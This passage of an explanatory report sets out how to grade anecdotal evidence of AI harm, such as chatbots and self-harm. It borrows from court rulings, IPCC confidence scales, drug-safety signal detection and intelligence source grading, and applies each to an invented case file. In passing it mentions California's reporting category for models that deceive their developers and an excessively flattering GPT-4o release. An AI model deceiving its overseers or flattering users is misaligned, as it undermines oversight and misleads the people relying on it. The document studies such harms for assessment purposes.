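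Money also affects which cases are brought. Lawyers who are paid a share of the damages have reason to prefer severe injuries and wealthy defendants. *Moffatt* reached a decision over a few hundred dollars because British Columbia has a tribunal for small disputes. Scattered harms, like those of the credit-scoring model that trackers would miss, may never lead to a lawsuit either, because no single victim has lost enough to sue or knows the cause. A register that listed harms only after a court ruling would therefore replace the reporting bias it gets from newspapers with a different one.

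### Bendectin and the limits of juries

Courts can also get causation wrong. Bendectin was a drug for nausea in pregnancy, and parents of children with birth defects began suing its manufacturer in the 1970s. In 1985 an Ohio jury that heard hundreds of claims together found that the plaintiffs had not proved causation. But in *Richardson v. Richardson-Merrell*, a jury in Washington, DC, blamed the drug for a child's limb defects. The trial judge set that verdict aside, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 1988.

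According to the US Supreme Court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), Merrell Dow's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused malformations in human fetuses. The plaintiffs' experts relied on animal studies, comparisons of chemical structure and reanalyses of the published data. The Court told federal judges to check that an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid before a jury hears it, and the plaintiffs eventually lost. Judges still apply this test, including in *Benavides*, where the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) ruled on expert evidence before the trial.

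Defenders of the legal view can answer that judges corrected the mistake, which is a good reason to wait for the appeal as well as the verdict. But the judges needed controlled studies to correct it, and doing so took them years. Roughly 3% of babies have birth defects whether or not the mother takes a drug, so many birth defects will follow the use of any common drug by chance. Similarly, some of the many people who use chatbots would have harmed themselves anyway. Cross-examination can expose a false story about one person, but it cannot show how often the same harm happens to people who did not use the product. A good controlled study should therefore count for more than a verdict as evidence of whether a class of systems causes harm.

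### What mandatory reporting adds

Mandatory reporting could supply some of the missing facts sooner, because it makes companies report what they know without waiting for a victim to sue. A mandatory report is still not a finding, and its value depends on how strong a causal link the law requires.

The EU's AI Act sets a fairly low threshold for reporting. Under Article 73, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The general deadline is 15 days after learning of the incident, falling to 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread harms or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The link may be indirect, as when a faulty analysis of a medical image leads a doctor to harm a patient, an example from draft guidelines the European Commission published in September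 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which the duty depends, to as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The threshold is high for most categories. The law covers injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the category for models that deceive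 their developers requires no injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours from 2027. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the deadline ran from when a developer had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, so developers would have had to report without waiting for proof.

These laws would improve a register's evidence unevenly. Mengesha and colleagues rank direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings, as the strongest basis for estimating trends. California's collision filings already provide a check on press-based counts. But Mengesha and colleagues note that European reports will go to different authorities with no duty to combine them, and that the American laws apply to only a handful of developers.

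Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few both help an industry learn from mistakes and punish those responsible, because fear of punishment discourages reporting. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a confidential voluntary system alongside the official ones. AI could use the same arrangement, with voluntary reports for discovering problems and compulsory ones for establishing responsibility. Anyone keeping a register of harms would then have to grade the two kinds separately, since a confidential report may be franker but harder for outsiders to check.

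### Grading the invented file

Under the legal view, the entry "conversational AI systems contribute to self-harm" gets low confidence. The twelve press stories and three lawsuits contain allegations about five events. The settlement without admission adds no evidence about causation, and the provider's statistic is a company disclosure about how people use the product. If the provider had admitted that the conversations took place, confidence that they occurred could rise, but confidence in the causal claim would not.

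A verdict against one provider, upheld on appeal, would justify fairly high confidence that a chatbot had contributed to one person's self-harm. High confidence in the broader entry would need a regulator's investigation of many cases or, better, a controlled study.

Low confidence in a claim doesn't mean that the claim is probably false. Such lawsuits are slow and often settle, so the file would probably contain no verdict even if chatbots had contributed to all five events. The absence of a verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the odds that the claim is true.

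## Climate assessment: rating evidence and agreement separately

Climate scientists need a way to rate claims that no formal procedure can settle, such as how far sea levels will rise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. It judges how good the evidence for a claim is and, separately, how far experts agree about it. It then combines the two into a confidence level, or declines to give one if there is too little to base it on.

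### The scales

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules. Report authors rate evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust" according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when there are several consistent, independent lines of high quality. Authors rate agreement, meaning consensus across the scientific community and not just within the writing team, as "low", "medium" or "high". Agreement differs from consistency because ten weak studies can have consistent results that few experts find convincing.

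The five confidence levels are very low, low, medium, high and very high. Confidence generally rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula connects them, and two teams could assign different levels to the same combination.

A separate scale translates probabilities into words.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
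| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of 95% is "likely" as well as "very likely". Authors may also use three extra terms, including "more likely than not" for probabilities above 50%, the same threshold that the tribunal applied in *Moffatt*. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

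For every key finding, authors also write a traceable account of the evidence, the degree of agreement and the reasoning that led to the rating. It may explain how they reconciled conflicting evidence and what they had to assume.

### When to withhold a confidence level

The guidance distinguishes six situations, which run roughly from the least knowledge to the most.

| Criterion | What authors know about a quantity | What they should report |
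|---|---|---|
| A | It is ambiguous, poorly understood or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| B | Its direction, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| C | Its order of magnitude | As for B, plus confidence in any assumption that strongly affects the result |
| D | A range | The probability of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
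| E | The probability of an event or a range of outcomes | That probability, provided confidence is high or very high |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, on the same condition |

Criterion A matters most for anecdotal evidence because, under it, authors should give no confidence level rather than a low one. If the effect could go in either direction, they should describe the evidence or conditions for each. They should also give no confidence level to any finding with limited evidence and low agreement. Authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are presenting them.

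When the evidence is overwhelming, authors can drop the ratings and state the finding as fact.

### Why confidence is not a probability

The IPCC's previous guidance, from 2005, gave each confidence level a number, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The IPCC's *Annex A*, which compares that guidance with its replacement, explains that the levels are now purely qualitative. An independent review had advised the IPCC in 2010 not to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. Many claims about AI are ill-defined in this way. If an analyst gives an 80% probability to "AI damages mental health" without specifying the systems, the people or the amount of damage, no later evidence can show whether 80% was about right.

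Some risk researchers object that confidence in a claim is just a degree of belief, which is what many statisticians mean by probability. But a probability alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In 2013, the IPCC used both scales for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. It had medium confidence that the probability of a figure above 6 °C is at most 10%. It had high confidence that the figure is "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, which leaves a probability of at most about a third for anything above 6 °C. These statements are compatible because the looser limit can have stronger support than the tighter one. Analysts can therefore raise their confidence without new evidence by making a less precise claim.

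### Claims that depend on other claims

Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to rate a finding separately from any finding it depends on. The IPCC's 2007 report kept two such findings apart. It called the warming of the climate "unequivocal", with no rating, but called it "very likely" that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century.

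Occurrence and causation in an AI incident are related in the same way. Suppose chat logs make it 90% probable that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply, and that such a reply, if given, had a 50% chance of contributing to an injury. The probability that the chatbot gave the reply and that it contributed to the injury is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If an analyst published only the 45%, readers would not know that most of the doubt is about causation, or which question needed more work.

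The premise can also be the doubtful part. Experts might be confident that a long power grid failure would kill people but know little about whether an AI system could cause one. Separate ratings let a register include such a hazard without exaggerating the evidence for it.

### The case for two ratings

A single confidence label hides the reason for uncertainty. "Medium confidence" might mean that a few good studies have persuaded nearly everyone, or that dozens of studies have left experts divided. More data would probably help in the first case, but it might not in the second, because experts already have plenty of data and interpret it differently.

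The scheme also suits claims that courts have not settled, because authors can give any level of confidence without waiting for a verdict. They can describe weak evidence without grading it. A reader who disagrees can use the traceable account to find the step they dispute, which isn't possible with a bare label.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down a judgement before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

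### What happens in practice

Few readers see the separate ratings. Evidence and agreement terms are common in the chapters of the IPCC's special reports on 1.5 °C of global warming (2018), land (2019), and the oceans and frozen regions (2019). But in the much more widely read summaries for policymakers, those terms make up none, 1.5% and 0.5% of the ratings, respectively, while confidence levels make up 79%, 94% and 98.5%. Low ratings also nearly disappear in the summaries.

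Twelve people who had helped write the two later reports and two members of the IPCC's elected leadership discussed these patterns in interviews. Nearly all thought the scheme reasonably effective, but space in the summaries is scarce, and governments may ask why they should read about findings in which scientists have little confidence. Most treated the step from evidence and agreement to confidence as a simple conversion. Two thought that giving a confidence level also meant taking personal responsibility for the claim. Some teams added the ratings after writing their text, so it is doubtful that the ratings guided their judgement. Only two of the fourteen had worked on an IPCC report on physical science, where probabilities are more common, so the interviews may not reflect practice there.

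Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, tested how experts interpret the scales. In 2018 they sent an online survey to people working on IPCC reports, and 346 opened it. The survey asked what confidence level, if any, they would give to seven of the nine possible combinations of evidence and agreement. More than 200 people answered for each combination. They gave higher confidence levels as evidence and agreement increased, and weighted evidence slightly more.

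When evidence and agreement were both low, only 12% declined to give a confidence level, although the guidance tells authors to report just the evidence and agreement in that case. Perhaps people feel obliged to use a five-point scale when they see one. Much of the evidence about AI harm would also be low on both measures, so people rating it may often ignore the rule that matters most for it.

Kause and colleagues also asked the experts what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely" when each term came with high or medium confidence. An answer counted as accurate if it fell within the official range.

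| Phrase | Accurate answers |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Medium confidence widened the experts' ranges and pulled them towards 50%. The experts apparently let confidence alter the probability, even though each likelihood term has a fixed definition. Many may have been new to IPCC work, but they were better placed to understand the terms than most readers.

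Members of the public also interpret the terms inconsistently. Kause and colleagues cite work by Budescu and colleagues, who asked people in several countries to translate the IPCC's likelihood terms into numbers. People tend to interpret the words to fit what they already believe. Printing the numerical range beside the word should reduce the inconsistency, so a register that calls something "likely" should add "66–100%".

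The scheme suits some disciplines better than others. In the survey, 81% of physical scientists but only 53% of social scientists said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, though only 16 physical scientists answered. One respondent complained that findings about human choices and values were being "shoehorned into current confidence language guidelines". Assessors of AI harm could have similar trouble, since much of their evidence is about how people behave.

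### Pressure from governments

*Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by De Pryck and Hulme, argues that the scales marginalise knowledge that is hard to rate, such as small anthropological studies and Indigenous knowledge, because every "key finding" needs a rating. Assessments can also omit important risks. In 2007, IPCC authors left out the rapid flow of ice sheets, although they noted the omission. A city that planned flood defences for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise might build them too low.

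The chapter also describes how governments exploit the wording. Delegates approve each summary sentence by sentence, and at a 2021 meeting Saudi Arabia's delegation repeatedly challenged statements that lacked an official rating or a number. The challenges slowed the meeting and raised doubts about findings that are hard to quantify. AI companies could use the same tactic if a register consulted them about its ratings.

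### Proposed changes

The IPCC began its seventh assessment cycle in 2023 without replacing the 2010 guidance. Its *Background material* (2026), which members of a steering committee wrote for two workshops in February, still cites that guidance. One workshop was to consider how systematic reviews could strengthen the IPCC's treatment of uncertainty. A systematic review searches for and appraises the relevant studies using a transparent, repeatable method.

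The other workshop dealt with Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge, which some participants in scientific assessments regard as "anecdotal". The June report on that workshop (IPCC, 2026) contains recommendations to accept a wider range of evidence and to write guidance on assessing it, but none that would change the confidence scale. The IPCC has the best-known scheme for rating evidence, yet it still has no settled method for evidence that comes from people's experience.

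In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific method for studies that measure the effects of climate policies. They argue that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement but should come from a process others can replicate. Their framework would base ratings on systematic reviews, with intermediate steps for topics that have none.

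The background paper also describes opportunities to combine the IPCC's approach with GRADE, a framework for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. GRADE's users check for five weaknesses: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. These checks are more concrete than asking whether evidence is "robust", and would work well on a file of AI incidents. Publication bias would cover newspapers' preference for striking cases, and indirectness would cover usage statistics offered as evidence of injury.

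### Whose agreement counts for AI

Applying the scheme to AI harm requires deciding whose agreement to measure. If twelve newspapers report the same legal complaint, their journalists agree about what it alleges, but perhaps none of them has investigated whether the allegation is true. Recording this as "high agreement" would be a serious error, because the twelve articles repeat one source and the journalists are not experts who have assessed it.

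Real agreement might come from psychiatrists who separately reviewed the chat logs and medical records and reached the same conclusion about the chatbot's role. The evidence would be more robust if different methods gave similar results, for example if a controlled study found the same effect as a comparison of hospital admissions before and after a company changed its chatbot. These methods have different weaknesses, so one mistake would be unlikely to explain both results.

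Often no expert has examined the claim. The IPCC's scale has no term for this, and "low agreement" could wrongly suggest that experts have looked at the evidence and disagreed. A register could include "not assessed" as a fourth option.

The IPCC's procedure would also be too slow and expensive to copy in full. A report can take three to four years and goes through several rounds of expert and government review. But a small team could still rate evidence and agreement separately, and write a traceable account a few sentences long.

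Having a language model assign the ratings would save more time. The IPCC's background paper opposes this for climate assessments, citing research in which general-purpose models tended to be overconfident. Newer models may do better, but anyone who used one would need to compare its ratings with experts' ratings. MIT's check of its incident tracker covered only classification.

### The case file on the IPCC's scales

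The invented entry, "conversational AI systems contribute to self-harm", depends on the simpler claim that some people discussed self-harm with a chatbot and then harmed themselves. This claim needs its own rating. If the three lawsuits include undisputed chat logs and medical records, the evidence would be at least medium, and medium or even high confidence would be reasonable. If the press stories and complaints only paraphrase the conversations, the evidence would be limited.

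The evidence for the causal claim is limited in either case, because there are five events and no comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot. The file contains no expert assessment of the cases, so agreement is "not assessed", or "low" if the register uses only the IPCC's terms. The claim also fits criterion A, because the effect could go in either direction. A chatbot might encourage one person to self-harm and persuade another to call a helpline. The causal claim therefore gets no confidence level.

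The provider's usage statistic might support an order-of-magnitude estimate of how many of its users discuss self-harm, which would fall under criterion C.

A traceable account for the entry could be this short:

> The evidence is limited, and agreement was not assessed. Twelve press stories and three lawsuits describe about five events. One lawsuit ended in a settlement without admission. A provider's usage statistic measures exposure but not harm. No study compares users with similar non-users, and chatbots may also direct some people to help. An independent review of the chat logs or a controlled study could change this assessment.

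Under the legal view, the same entry got low confidence. Readers could take "low" to mean that somebody examined the causal claim and found it weak. An empty confidence field beside this account would show that nobody has been able to judge the claim yet. If the register's format requires a level, "low" would still be defensible, because self-harm is a major concern and the account explains the rating.

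## Drug safety: treating reports as signals to investigate

Clinical trials are usually too small and too short to reveal a medicine's rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring medicines after approving them, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects without having to prove that the drug caused them. These reports are anecdotal in the same sense as most reports of AI harm. Regulators decide at each stage whether the evidence justifies the next step, and that evidence can fall well short of proof.

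### From signal to action

A signal suggests a possible causal link between a medicine and a side effect that deserves investigation. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), the side effect may be new, or it may be a known one that appears to have become more frequent or severe. In the EU, a signal can pass through six stages.

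| Stage | What happens | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Analysts read reports or run statistics on them | A signal |
| Validation | They check whether the evidence justifies further analysis | Validated or non-validated signal |
| Confirmation | A designated regulator decides within 30 days whether an EU committee should examine it | Confirmed or non-confirmed signal |
| Prioritisation | The committee considers the possible harm to patients | A timetable for assessment, or no further work |
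| Assessment | A lead assessor reviews all the relevant data, including trials | A new or changed risk, or a refuted signal |
| Action | The committee makes a recommendation | A warning, a new study, a restriction or no action |

Assessors do much of the work of judging anecdotes during validation. They remove duplicate reports, then count the cases that support a causal link, such as those where the timing fits and nothing else explains the event. They also look for a plausible mechanism and a consistent pattern across cases, and compare the number of cases with the number of patients who took the drug.

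Some labels are easy to misread. A "confirmed" signal is one the committee should examine, and the European Medicines Agency warns that the term doesn't imply causation. A signal is "refuted" when assessors could not establish causation at the time, so later evidence may revive it. An AI register that borrowed this process would do better with plainer labels, such as "under investigation" and "not established".

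Assessors prioritize signals by the strength of the evidence, but also by how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the drug, whether those people are especially vulnerable, and what would happen to patients who stopped treatment. A weak signal of a fatal reaction may get attention before a strong signal of a rash. Companies usually have two months to supply more data, and the committee has another two to assess it, but a company that finds a problem needing urgent attention must notify regulators within three working days. Regulators can also take protective measures before an assessment ends. A risk register that records only confidence can't show that a poorly supported claim deserves urgent work.

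### Grading a single case

Assessors also grade how likely it is that a drug caused the event in an individual report, but there is no agreed method for doing this. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that had found 34 methods by 2008.

One common method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), which runs the WHO's database of suspected side effects. Assessors use their overall judgement to rate each case "certain", "probable", "possible", "unlikely", "conditional" (more information is coming) or "unassessable". Broadly, a case is "possible" if the timing fits but an illness or another drug could also explain the event. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the patient improved after stopping the drug. "Certain" requires stronger evidence,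 including a convincing response to stopping the drug.

The Naranjo score uses ten questions instead of an overall judgement. The four in the table account for most of the points, and an answer of "don't know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve after withdrawal of the drug or a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
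| Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 |

The other six questions are worth at most one point each. They cover earlier conclusive reports, the response to a placebo, toxic levels in the blood, the effect of changing the dose, past reactions to similar drugs, and objective confirmation of the event. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

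Stopping and restarting a drug is informative because it allows a comparison of the same patient on and off the drug. If a rash fades when someone stops taking a drug and returns when they restart it, a constant factor such as their genes can't explain the change by itself. But doctors rarely restart a drug that may have nearly killed a patient, so evidence from restarting is often missing.

Missing answers lower the score. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) describes children who repeatedly developed fever and low white-cell counts during chemotherapy. All the investigators thought the drugs were definitely responsible, but the cases scored too few points to be rated "definite". Gallagher and colleagues also point out that nobody had justified the number of points for each question.

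Assessors agree only moderately. Gallagher and colleagues had seven assessors apply the Naranjo score to two sets of 40 cases and measured chance-corrected agreement of 0.45 and 0.44 out of a possible 1. With their own replacement, a flowchart called the Liverpool tool, agreement was 0.48 and 0.60. When Mouton and colleagues tried the Liverpool tool with four South African assessors who had not designed it, agreement was only 0.27. The same assessors reached 0.61 with the looser WHO-UMC categories, and two of them chose the same category in 34 of 48 cases. More explicit rules don't guarantee more consistent grades. Individual habits also affected the grades, as one assessor leaned towards "probable" and another towards "unlikely" whichever method they used.

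### Language models as assessors

The US Food and Drug Administration received more than two million reports in 2025, far too many for experts to assess one by one. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, October 2026) tested whether language-model agents could help. One agent searched the medical literature, another checked the drug's label, a third classified the event as an objective sign or a subjective symptom, and a fourth wrote a causal assessment. A junior human assessor turned the agents' reasoning into Naranjo scores.

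The test covered 1,562 pairs of a drug and an event, drawn from 215 reports. The agents' final category matched the experts' in 79.4% of pairs, and the chance-corrected agreement was 0.587. This is similar to the agreement between human assessors in the earlier studies, but the comparison makes the system look better than it is. The experts rated 867 pairs "doubtful", 685 "possible", only 10 "probable" and none "definite", so a program that always answered "doubtful" would have matched them 56% of the time. One report supplied 371 of the pairs. The junior assessor also appears to have drafted the expert scores, which could have made the two sets more alike.

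The results for individual questions are more useful for AI harm. The agents and experts agreed perfectly about re-exposure, but only because every pair scored 0. Only 16 pairs earned a point for improvement after withdrawal. Agreement was lowest on alternative causes, at 85.4% of pairs, or 0.269 after correcting for chance. Where the scores differed, those based on the agents' reasoning were usually lower than the experts'. Lopez and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer models may reason better, but they can't recover treatment dates that nobody recorded. The study's rules also class psychiatric disorders as subjective symptoms, which would be a poor fit for many alleged chatbot harms.

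### Looking for patterns across reports

Regulators also use a statistical method called disproportionality analysis to find drugs with an unusually high share of reports about one kind of event. To see how it works, suppose a database holds 2,000 reports of AI harm, each about a different case.

| System | Reports mentioning self-harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 30 | 170 | 200 |
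| Other AI systems | 45 | 1,755 | 1,800 |

Self-harm appears in 30 of 200 reports about companion chatbots, or 0.15, and in 45 of 1,800 reports about other systems, or 0.025. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

0.15 / 0.025 = 6

Self-harm therefore makes up six times as large a share of the reports about companion chatbots. Analysts commonly flag a combination with at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024). Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and here it is about 74. Another common rule requires at least three or five reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. In the example, the interval runs from about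 3.9 to 9.3. *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS*, which screens American reports from 2025, uses these rules together and treats combinations with at least ten reports as more robust.

Low thresholds give investigators too many false alarms, while high ones delay the discovery of real reactions. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends limiting false alarms by raising the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a real side effect may increase risk only slightly.

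The ratio of 6 compares shares of reports and does not account for the number of users, so it does not mean that companion chatbots make self-harm six times as likely. Suppose companion chatbots have 20 million users and the other systems have 15 million. Companion chatbots would then have 1.5 self-harm reports per million users, and the other systems would have 3. The ratio would still be 6, because users of the other systems also report many harms of other kinds. The ratio also does not show causation. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published analyses, which found that many had overstated causal links or used the results to compare the safety of drugs.

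### Publicity, masking and the missing count of users

Publicity can produce a surge of reports without any change in the harm. After cerivastatin, one of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, was withdrawn, reports of severe muscle breakdown with other statins increased in a "ripple effect". Statins occasionally cause this condition, so the extra reports were not necessarily false. Cutroneo and colleagues also mention that reports of heart failure with DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, increased before anyone had established a link.

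A well-publicised lawsuit could do the same to the invented database. If it prompted 20 more reports of self-harm involving companion chatbots, the count would be 50 of 220 and the ratio would rise to 9.1. If general publicity instead doubled reports of every kind about companion chatbots, the count would be 60 of 400 and the ratio would stay at 6. The European Medicines Agency suggests tracking ratios over time alongside raw counts, since a ratio is less sensitive to attention that affects a whole product. Analysts can also compare reports from before and after the publicity. Later studies suggest that publicity distorts signal detection less than once feared, but they concern drugs, which have large databases and many reports from health professionals. An AI tracker built from news articles depends on publicity for nearly all its entries.

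Masking has the opposite effect. When one product attracts a great many reports of an event, the event looks common across the database, and the same problem with another product no longer stands out. Suppose the invented database gains 200 reports about a notorious homework assistant, 155 of which mention self-harm. The share for other systems rises to 200 of 2,000, or 0.10, and the ratio for companion chatbots falls to 1.5. That is below the usual threshold, although nothing about the chatbots has changed, so a low ratio does not prove that a product is safe. Analysts who suspect masking can remove the notorious product's reports and recalculate, which in this example would bring the ratio back to 6.

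The people who use a product may also differ from those who don't. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so reports of pancreatitis among people taking diabetes drugs may reflect the disease. Companion chatbots may similarly attract people who are already lonely or depressed. Comparing products with similar users can help, but this can also hide a real harm. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that heart damage from one cancer drug may not stand out against other cancer drugs that also damage the heart. Comparing companion chatbots with each other would likewise miss a harm that they all cause.

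These remedies don't supply the number of users. Drug regulators can look for it in prescription and health records, then commission a study comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't. For chatbots, the provider has the best data on use. A single disclosed percentage, such as OpenAI's 0.15%, is a poor substitute for data that others can match to health outcomes.

### Withdrawal and re-exposure for a chatbot

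Most of the evidence that assessors look for in a drug case has a counterpart for chatbots, though each has a weakness.

| Evidence in a drug case | Chatbot counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dates of chats and of symptoms | Distress may have led to the chats |
| Withdrawal | The person stops using it or loses access | Crises often pass anyway, and losing a companion can be distressing |
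| Re-exposure | The person starts using it again | A relapse may have prompted the return |
| Dose | Messages or hours per day | People may chat more because they feel worse |
| Alternative causes | Illness, bereavement, drugs or other online contacts | Chat logs may not mention them |

Involuntary breaks are the most informative. If a service fails for a week, feeling better isn't why users stopped, so an improvement is easier to attribute to the break. But a single suicide attempt can't fade and return as a rash does, so assessors would have to follow something that recurs, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. When the person has died, there is no later response to observe. The assessors in the study by Mouton and colleagues said they did not know how to proceed through the Liverpool flowchart in such cases.

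Investigators can also replay a conversation many times to see how often the chatbot gives the same dangerous reply. Because this tests the chatbot without re-exposing the person, it could show that the reply was typical of that model, but not whether it affected anyone.

All of this requires more complete records than a few screenshots. Assessors would need both sides of every conversation, with the time of each message, including the days before and after the harm. They would also need the exact model version, the hidden instructions and stored memories it was using, and any safety warnings it gave. The person or their family would have to supply dated medical records and details of any other chatbots the person used. Because these records are intimate, a public tracker should probably publish an independent assessor's conclusions rather than the records themselves.

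Frequent updates weaken the analogy further. A drug's active ingredient normally stays the same, so regulators can combine reports from different years. A chatbot can keep its name while its model, instructions and safety filters all change. Someone who quits in March and returns in June may be using a different system, in which case a relapse would not count as re-exposure in the medical sense. The 30 invented reports might be split evenly across six versions. Combining them could lead investigators to blame the current model for an older one's faults, while separating them would leave only five reports on each version.

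The closest equivalent in medicine to an AI model update is a change in manufacturing quality. The European Medicines Agency suggests looking for quality problems by checking for sudden changes in how often people report harm from a product. AI developers could do the same after each update. OpenAI's excessively flattering version of GPT-4o, from April 2025, would have been a good test of this method. A provider could also move randomly chosen users to a new version first and compare them with everyone else, which would provide much stronger evidence than reports alone.

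### Proposals for adverse event reporting in AI

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would apply several parts of this system to AI. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended adverse event reporting to California, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm. They expect that existing regulators could act on many of the reported problems, perhaps without new powers specific to AI. For example, a health regulator could follow up a report about a medical chatbot. Reviewing existing regulators' powers would also show where none of them can act. They also say that the threshold for reporting duties should suit the purpose of those duties. AI policy often uses thresholds based on computing power, but a threshold based on the number of users would be better for finding widespread harm, since a companion app that needs little computing power may reach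 millions of people.

Disproportionality analysis also depends on consistent categories. Drug regulators code events with a shared medical dictionary. If one AI tracker records "self-harm" and another "emotional distress", their counts can't be combined reliably. The OECD's 2025 work on a common reporting framework addresses this problem. In 2026, Wei and Heim used a study of other industries to argue for confidential reporting alongside compulsory reporting, and Abraham and colleagues proposed a panel of experts to interpret the results.

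An AI reporting form should be open to users, families and clinicians. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 place the main duty to report on companies, whereas the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* describes patients and health professionals as critical to its system. A psychiatrist who sees three patients with similar delusions about a chatbot may recognise a pattern that the provider cannot see in its logs. The form should ask for the product, the dates of use, when symptoms began, what happened after the person stopped using it and what else might explain the harm. Staff would still need the power to request logs from the provider, because few users would know which model version they had used.

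### The case file as a signal

The invented entry, "conversational AI systems contribute to self-harm", can enter the process as a signal because it concerns a possible causal link that deserves checking. Its twelve press stories and three lawsuits count as about five cases. If they show only that five people used a chatbot and later harmed themselves, the signal should probably fail validation, because five cases could easily be coincidence. It should pass if logs from several cases show that, shortly before the self-harm, the chatbot encouraged it or discouraged the person from seeking help.

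The Naranjo score was designed for drugs, but it shows which missing facts matter. Suppose that in one case the self-harm followed the conversations (+2) and a hospital record confirms the injury (+1). Apart from the question about other causes, the remaining answers, including those on withdrawal and re-exposure, are unknown. If an earlier illness could explain the self-harm on its own (−1), the total is 2, or "possible". If assessors can rule out other causes (+2), it is 5, or "probable". The category therefore depends on whether other causes can be ruled out, the question on which the agents and the experts disagreed most. Most such cases involve a history of illness, so "possible" is the safer grade.

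The file can't be used for a disproportionality analysis because it contains no reports about other systems or other harms. The provider's usage statistic gives some idea of exposure, but five publicised cases are no basis for calculating a rate.

If the logs show harmful replies, the register should record a validated signal and state that causation is possible but not established. The signal should have high priority because the harm is severe and can be irreversible, and the usage statistic suggests that many people have relevant conversations. The next steps would be to obtain the full logs and model versions for the five cases, ask clinicians to review them independently, and commission a controlled study. Meanwhile, the provider could make it easier to reach a crisis service from the chat, which would cost little and could help even if chatbots do not cause self-harm. Withdrawing the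 chatbot from everyone would need stronger evidence, since some users may rely on it for support.

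## Intelligence analysis: grading the source, the claim and the judgement

Intelligence analysts often have to advise a government before the evidence is complete, and some of their sources may be lying. So they grade three things separately: the source of a report, the claim it contains, and the judgement they draw from all the reports.

### A letter for the source and a number for the claim

The Admiralty code, which NATO members use, gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The definitions below condense those in a US Army field manual, which Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* summarises.

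| Letter | The source | Number | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has always been reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Is usually reliable | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
| C | Is fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true: reasonably logical, and agrees with some other information |
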